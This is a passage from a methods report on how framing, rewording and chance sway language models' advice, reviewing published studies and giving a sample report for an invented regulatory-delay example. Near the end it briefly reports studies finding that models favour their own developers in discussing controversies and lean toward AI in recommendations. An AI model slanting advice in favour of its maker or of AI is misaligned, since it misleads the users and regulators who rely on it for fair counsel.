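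The estimate is also very imprecise when there are few things to compare. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how well models' safety scores hold up across different benchmarks and software around the model. Its estimate of G from five models was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. A framing test compares only two frames, so a coefficient for the frames would be nearly useless.

### Consistency and robustness scores for AI agents

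*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), defines a broader set of measures for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The 12 measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and two of them are close to the measures in a framing test.

*Outcome consistency* measures whether an agent succeeds or fails at the same tasks each time. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A tester can apply the same formula to advice by using the rate at which the model recommends the delay as p. The score for the delay data is then 0.22. It gives the same information as same-prompt disagreement, 2p(1 − p), because (2p − 1)² equals 1 minus twice that disagreement.

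With few runs the score is too high, for the same reason that putting observed shares into 2p(1 − p) makes a model look more consistent than it is. With the five runs per task that Rabanser and colleagues used, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.20 on average, not 0. The model in the delay example would score about 0.34 with five answers per wording, instead of 0.22 with 20. An earlier preprint misstated the calculation, so anyone reusing the measure should take it from the published version.

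*Prompt robustness* is accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. It needs an answer key, so it can't be used for the delay question, which has no agreed right answer. It also compares only averages, so an agent that solves one half of the tasks with the original instructions and the other half with the paraphrases scores 1, even though the result changed on every task.

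Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for airline customer service. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Prompt robustness varied widely between models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so the results may overstate the consistency users would see at ordinary settings.

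The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The team leaves safety out because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure. In a framing test, averaging the gap, the disagreement and the range would likewise hide the separate figures, and the result would have no clear meaning.

### Stable advice can be wrong

None of these measures shows whether the advice is good. A model that always recommends the delay would have zero disagreement at all three levels, as would one that always recommends release.

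*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) tested this on a task with a reference answer. Riasat gave three models the same table of statistics on gene activity and asked them to choose genes according to stated rules. The reference list came from DESeq2, a standard statistical program. Each prompt was run ten times, and the lists were compared with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. The index runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

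| Comparison | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs, choosing 20 borderline genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same choice and the reference list | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Two wordings of a similar request | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

All three models gave the same gene list each time a prompt was repeated, but only Gemini's list matched the reference. Claude's list also stayed the same when the wording changed, but none of its genes were correct, and in another task it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. Gemini's list changed almost completely between the two wordings. One wording put more weight on statistical significance and the other on effect size, so part of that change may be a reasonable response to a different request. The study used a single dataset, but it still shows that a repeatable answer can be wrong.

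Agreement between models doesn't show that they are correct either. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with those of trained human observers, and relying on unanimous votes made the ratings a worse guide to how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error, so most of the error was shared across models and prompts.

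Instability is still a useful warning that answers may be wrong. Barrie and colleagues point out that a model with unstable labels is unlikely to be accurate across repeated analyses. Taparia and colleagues found that on trivia questions the failure rate was 83% when answers varied a lot with both phrasing and random sampling, and still 17% when they varied little with either.

### A sample report for the delay question

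Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports include the variation between runs for each task and the sensitivity to rephrased prompts. It also asks that no one present a single run as proof of reliable performance. A report on a framing test can follow this advice in about a page. The entries below complete the invented example, and the model and dates are also made up.

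| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the regulator require a 90-day delay before the release? The prompts list no options. |
| Model | "Model X", version of 1 October 2026. The service returned the same name with every answer. |
| Dates | 9 and 10 November 2026, in 20 rounds that each contained all ten wordings in random order |
| Settings | Developer's defaults, with reasoning on at medium effort and no adjustable temperature. New conversation for each answer, no caching, no extra instructions. |
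| Frames | Good news: no serious fault in 80% of comparable models. Bad news: a serious fault in 20%. |
| Wordings | Five per frame, without shared templates. The tester wrote them before seeing any answers, two people checked them against the fact sheet, and the report includes all ten in full. |
| Answers | 20 per wording, 200 in all, with no refusals and no unclear recommendations |
| Coding | Two people coded every answer without knowing its frame. They agreed on 94 of 100 in each frame (kappa 0.88 for good news, 0.86 for bad news), and a third person settled the other 12. |
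| Rate for delay, good news | 55% (25% to 80% across five wordings) |
| Rate for delay, bad news | 70% (45% to 90% across five wordings) |
| Wording variation | Standard deviation of 18 points within a frame, after removing sampling noise |
| Disagreement between two answers | Same prompt 41%, same frame but different wording 47%, different frames 48% |
| Gap | Bad news raises the rate for delay by 15 points |
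| 95% interval for the gap | −15 to +45 points, from a t-test on the ten wording rates (p = 0.28) |
| Margin | 10 points either way, which the tester chose before collecting answers. The 90% interval of −9 to +39 does not fit inside it. |
| Smallest effect the test could reliably detect | About 41 points |
| Verdict | Inconclusive. The test neither shows a framing effect nor rules out one large enough to matter. Two people who ask this question in the same words will get different recommendations about four times in ten. |

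## What published tests of advice have found

Published tests have found that framing can change a model's answers, but few show how much of the change comes from wording and how much from chance. Three recent studies compare gain and loss frames. Zhang and colleagues asked models for high-stakes advice, Chandramouli and Gernand had models choose between a safe option and a gamble, and Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models pairs of money gambles in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* Three other studies don't use gain and loss frames but measure how much answers vary between wordings or repeats.

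| Study | What changes between prompts | Answers to an identical prompt | Wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gain or loss description of the same odds | 1 in the main test, 3 in a smaller one | One framed sentence per frame |
| Chandramouli and Gernand | Gain or loss description of the same outcomes | 30 | 3 for the original scenarios, 1 for the mirrored ones |
| Ge and colleagues | Winning or losing money | 10 | 1, plus a side test of 3 opening phrases |
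| Shrivastava and colleagues | Wording of a crisis briefing | Sets of 20 at temperature 1, a single answer at temperature 0 | 20 |
| Nguyen and Ahmad | Tone and persona in survey instructions | 10, for one prompt only | 30 |
| Haase and colleagues | Instructions for a creative task | 100 | 10 |

### Advice on treatments, investments and careers

Zhang and colleagues described each decision once with the chance of a good outcome and once with the chance of not getting it. In one scenario, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario appeared with success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

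The recommendation changed in 32.4% of matched sets, nearly always into or out of "uncertain". It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% (42 of 6,644), so a tester who counted only those reversals would have missed nearly all the changes. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 63% of sets, and the other six models did so in 22% to 33%. The written explanations also changed, and raters who did not know the frame scored the action as riskier in the loss answers (3.51 out of 5) than in the gain answers (3.24).

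The models ran at temperature zero, so the 32.4% roughly measures how often the most likely recommendation changed and doesn't show how much the probability of each recommendation changed.

Only the smaller test, with three models, 32 scenarios and three answers to each prompt, has a baseline for chance. Answers from different frames disagreed in 34.3% of comparisons, and answers to the same prompt in 7.1%, an average gap of about 27 points that chance alone cannot explain. Changing the frame can add at most 100 points of disagreement for any one pair of prompts, so this gap means that the frame changed the recommendation rates in at least about 27% of the pairs. However, the 7.1% was measured at temperature zero, and users of an ordinary chat app would probably see more disagreement between repeats.

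The study separates the effect of framing from the effect of wording much less well. Zhang and colleagues rewrote each scenario in a conversational style, and the change rate barely moved (36.8% with the original templates and 34.2% with the new ones). But they rewrote only the text around the gain or loss sentence, so the whole study rests on one sentence pattern per frame. Every loss prompt also contains "will not", and no gain prompt does. *Prompting from the bench* found that adding a negation was enough to shift models' judgments about the meaning of words, so part of the effect may come from the negation rather than the mention of a bad outcome. Testing several loss sentences without "not", such as "there is a 40% chance that it will fail", would help to separate the two.

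Zhang and colleagues also tried two remedies. Stating both probabilities in one sentence cut the change rate from 34.2% to 6.7%. This is a sensible fix for a product, but it doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to framing. In the paper's example, the gain and loss sentences become the same sentence, which gives both the 60% and the 40%. The two prompts are then identical, so the remaining 6.7% is same-prompt disagreement, which is why it is so close to 7.1%. The other remedy kept the framed sentence and told the model to work out the complementary probability and ignore the phrasing. That cut the change rate only to 22.8%, so most of the effect remained.

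The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its recommendation in 22.8% of sets in the main test and 32.0% in the smaller conversational one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 32.6% to 14.1%. The smaller test used different wordings and far fewer scenarios, and either could explain why the rates changed. The 7.1% baseline is an average over three models, so it may not fit Gemini or Claude individually.

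### Choices between a safe option and a gamble

Chandramouli and Gernand asked models to make a choice instead of giving advice. In each scenario, 600 people, 600 machines, 600 hectares or $600,000 are at risk. The safe option keeps a third of them for certain, and the gamble keeps either everything or nothing. The models answered with a single letter at a temperature of 1. In some runs, they could first open cards with information about the options, such as cost, timing and the worst case.

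Without cards, all six models chose the safe option less often when the options were worded as losses, by 27 to 79 percentage points. Each model gave 120 answers per frame, so the standard error of each gap is at most about 6.5 points, and sampling noise cannot explain gaps this large. With two cards, the gap was smaller in every model.

| Model | Gap, no cards | Gap, two cards | Gap, two cards, paraphrases pooled |
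|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 44 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 13 |

The first two columns of gaps use the original wording of each scenario and its mirrored version. The last column adds the paraphrases, as the researchers' analysis plan specified. Including them changes some conclusions. With a margin of 10 points, framing affects GPT-4.1 at two cards in one comparison, but in the other the gap is small enough not to matter. Across all the runs with cards, 2 of 18 gaps fall within the margin without the paraphrases and 6 of 18 with them.

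Only the original scenarios have paraphrases, so pooling gives them three times the weight of the mirrored ones. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the remaining gap came from the mirrored outbreak scenario, which counts for less after pooling. Pooling also doubles the number of answers, which narrows the intervals, although the extra answers come from the same four topics.

Treating the topics as the units, as in the test on wording rates, gives a more cautious result. For each of the four topics, the paper reports how many of 90 runs with cards chose the safe option in each frame. GPT-4.1's gaps between frames are 27 points for the outbreak, 1 for the storm and zero for the other two, an average of 7 with a 95% interval of about −14 to +28. GPT-4o-mini's gaps are 53, 79, 40 and 42 points, an average of 54 with an interval of about 25 to 82. Both intervals are rough because there are only four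 topics. GPT-4o-mini would very probably show the effect in new scenarios of this kind. For GPT-4.1, the data neither confirm an effect nor rule out a large one, even though the model falls within the 10-point margin at four cards by the intervals Chandramouli and Gernand used.

The smaller gap with cards is also hard to interpret. Most of the details on the cards count against the gamble, so reading them could push a model towards the safe option without making it less sensitive to framing. Models with cards also answered in two steps, so the prompt format changed too. More cards did not always narrow the gap, and GPT-4o-mini's grew from 36 points with two cards to 66 with four. In a comparison with 198 students, those who opened at most one card chose the safe option 19 points less often in the loss scenarios than in the gain scenarios. However, the students always saw the gain scenarios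 first, and the two sets covered different topics, so the effect of framing can't be separated from the effects of topic and order.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested many more models but used even fewer prompts. It gave 82 models a voting problem that sets a person's own interest against the group's. Models chose the option labelled B in 4.3% of answers to one description and 68.8% of answers to a logically equivalent one. With 20 answers from each model to each prompt, chance is not a plausible explanation. But the 3,280 answers work out to 40 per model, so each frame had only one prompt. One prompt stressed individual risk and the other had a cooperative tone, so the 64-point gap may not extend to other ways of writing them.

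### Why reasoning models looked steady on gambles

Ge and colleagues sorted their models into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose almost like someone who maximises the expected payoff, and the researchers describe them as insensitive to gain-loss framing. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, were highly sensitive to it. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33.4% of sets and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.6%, higher rates than for several models that answer directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies, so differences between the models tested cannot fully explain why the results differ.

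The two studies changed different things. Ge and colleagues used three pairs of gambles. In one, the model chooses between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a certain $3,500. In the loss version, it chooses between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a certain loss of $3,500. This changes the problem itself, not just its description. The gamble has the better expected payoff for gains ($4,000 against $3,500) and the worse one for losses, so a model that compares expected payoffs should switch options.

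Their measure of consistency takes this into account. If p is the share of answers that choose a given option, the score is

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

A model scores 1 if it always takes the gamble for gains and the certain loss for losses, but also if it always takes the sure gain and gambles to avoid the sure loss. Tversky and Kahneman found the second pattern in people, and it is what most researchers mean by gain-loss framing. A high score alone is therefore not enough to show that a model resists framing. Better evidence is that the reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-payoff maximiser, because matching the maximiser requires the right choice in both versions.

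The difference is probably due in large part to calculation. Each of the three gambles has a best answer in expected payoff, which a reasoning model can work out. The startup question has none, since it doesn't say how much the user could win or lose. Mikaelson and colleagues gave the same explanation for why newer models are steadier on gambles. Half of Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios would test this idea well, because calculation doesn't settle the choice in them. A guaranteed 200 out of 600 has the same expected outcome as a one-in-three chance of all 600. But they tested no reasoning models, and they turned off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

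The answer options also differed. Ge and colleagues made models choose between A and B, while Zhang and colleagues also allowed "uncertain", and nearly all the changes they found were to or from that answer. GPT-5 reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 1.5% of sets and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.2%. If Zhang and colleagues had forced a choice, both models might have looked steady. Alternatively, answers that moved from "uncertain" to "no" might have moved from a weak "yes" to "no", making the framing effect look worse.

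Sampling noise may account for some of the rest. GPT-5 gave one answer per frame and was not among the three models in the repeated test, so it is unknown how much of its 33.4% would appear between two identical prompts. A tester could settle this by giving one reasoning model the startup question with and without the sums at stake, and with and without the "uncertain" option, and repeating every prompt.

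Ge and colleagues handled sampling noise well. They collected ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1, reversed the order of the options, and found that collecting 50 answers instead made little difference. Their evidence on wording is thin because they varied the opening phrase but not the description of the gambles. They tried three openings on eight models, such as "Here are" in place of "You will be provided with", and the two groups of models remained distinct. The "DH gap" in their title is the difference between choices from stated odds and choices from a list of past payoffs. Conversational models chose very differently in the two cases, but the list doesn't always give the same information as the stated odds. In the paper's own example, the stated chance of winning is 70%, while the history shows 15 wins in 20, or 75%.

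### Rewording against chance in crisis advice

The 2024 wargame study by Shrivastava and colleagues tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it is still useful because it compared the effect of rewording with chance variation in free-text advice. The researchers made 20 prompts with the same meaning by writing two alternatives to each bullet point of the crisis briefing and choosing at random among the three versions of each point. They collected one answer to each prompt at temperature zero and used their text-similarity score to measure how much the answers differed.

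In one study, equivalent rewordings at temperature zero changed the answers less than sampling at a temperature of 1 did, in every model. They changed the answers about as much as sampling at a temperature of 0.2, except in GPT-4, where they changed them less. These results support a much weaker claim than the one in the study's abstract, which is that equivalent rewordings can produce more inconsistency than temperature sampling does for most models. Changing the countries, the crisis or the model's role had a larger effect, making most models' answers vary about as much as at temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8. But those changes alter the facts, so different advice could be reasonable.

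The results also don't show that wording matters less than chance, because they compare the effect of wording at one temperature with the effect of chance at another. Such a comparison can make either effect look larger. Suppose a model answers the delay question in one word, and its exact rates at a temperature of 1 match the invented data. At that temperature, two answers to the same prompt disagree 41% of the time. At a temperature of 0, each wording always gets the same answer, and two wordings of the same frame disagree in 50% of pairs. Comparing 50% with 41% makes wording seem to matter more than chance, but at a temperature of 1, rewording raises disagreement only from 41% to 47%.

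### How much of the variation is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad turned the same concern into a single number. They wanted to know whether a model's answers to a values survey, on topics such as happiness, trust and abortion, reveal anything about the model or only reflect noise. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread between repeats + spread between wordings) / spread between models

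where each spread is a standard deviation. Above 1, the noise in a model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 model-question pairs, or 42%. The median was 0.87 and the worst case 5.56. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini had a median of zero.

The ratio suggests that a good deal of published work on models' values rests on unstable answers, but the figures for individual models need care. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave identical repeats because the researchers queried it at settings meant to be deterministic, so its ratio is a lower limit. For hosted models, the paper gives conflicting temperatures for the reworded prompts, each company's default in one part and zero in another. If the default is right, each of the 30 wordings received one randomly drawn answer, so the spread between wordings includes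 sampling noise, which the ratio then counts twice. A model whose answers didn't depend on wording, but whose repeated answers had a standard deviation of 0.5, would also show a spread of about 0.5 between wordings, making the numerator 1.0 instead of 0.5.

The 30 prompts also vary more than paraphrases do, because they combine ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. Someone who speaks combatively may well be asking for a different kind of answer. When the researchers made a smaller change, replacing "the role of God" with the survey's own phrase, "How important is God", the median ratio for that question still fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

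A tester could adapt the ratio to framing by putting the gap between frames in the denominator. For the delay question, the standard deviation is about 45 points for a single answer and about 18 for the wordings. Their sum divided by the gap of 15 points gives a ratio of about 4.2. A ratio this high means that one answer is weak evidence of a framing effect. The tester may still be able to measure the gap, because the ratio uses the spread of single answers and doesn't depend on how many the tester collects.

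The ratio also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Adding a model with very unusual views would increase the spread between models and lower the other models' ratios, even though their answers hadn't changed.

In a plastic-bottle task that Haase and colleagues gave to 12 models, differences between answers from the same model to the same prompt accounted for 10% of the variation in originality and 34% of the variation in the number of ideas. Differences between models accounted for another 41% and 51%, but these don't affect someone who uses only one model. Without them, repeats account for about 18% of the remaining variation in originality and 69% in the number of ideas. Chance is therefore the main reason two answers from one model differ in the number of ideas.

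Five of the study's prompts tried to improve the ideas, for example by telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. The four with minor changes, such as a paraphrase or added spelling mistakes, scored about the same as the baseline for originality. So the 36% of variation in originality attributed to prompts came mainly from asking for something different. Rewording alone, which is what matters for a framing test, had little effect on this task, though the task was creative, had a single object, and involved no recommendation.

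### Advice about AI regulation and releases

No published test appears to separate the effects of framing, wording and chance in advice about AI regulation or developers' safety decisions. The closest work measures other kinds of bias.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed controversies about their own developers more favourably than controversies about other companies (p < 0.00001). In one example, a model given a news article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data answered that the allegation alone did not justify regulating DeepSeek more. The facts of each controversy differ along with the company, so the result is evidence that the models favour their own developers, but not of a framing effect.

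Models may also lean towards AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models repeatedly put AI first when asked for ranked recommendations on what to study or invest in. In a test of the delay question, this lean would lower the share of answers recommending delay under both good news and bad news, so it would mostly cancel out when the two shares are compared. A model could therefore show no framing effect and still give slanted advice.

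*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares releasing a new model to everyone with giving it to defenders first, using estimates from a panel of language models. The researchers ran simulations to see how uncertainty in these estimates affects the best strategy. The simulations account for disagreement within the panel. But a different framing of the questions could shift all the estimates in the same direction, and simulations based on the original estimates would not reveal that.

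*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) measures which principles 27 models follow in dilemmas such as whether to help a user resign from a job on the spot. Each model answered 420 prompts once each, covering ten scenarios in 21 paraphrases and two option orders. Results from single paraphrases typically differed from one another by a distance of 0.16. The average over all 21 had a standard error of 0.035, which is 0.16 divided by the square root of 21.

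In that design, the researchers counted an answer only if the model chose the same principle in both option orders, which would distort a framing test. This rule removes answers that depend on the order, but it also removes many that differ only by chance. If a model chooses one option 70% of the time whatever the order, it picks that option twice in 49% of pairs and the other option twice in 9%. Among the pairs that are kept, the rate is 49 / 58, or 84%, so the filter makes the model's preference look stronger than it is. Someone testing the delay question could use the 21 paraphrases and the two orders, but should keep every answer.
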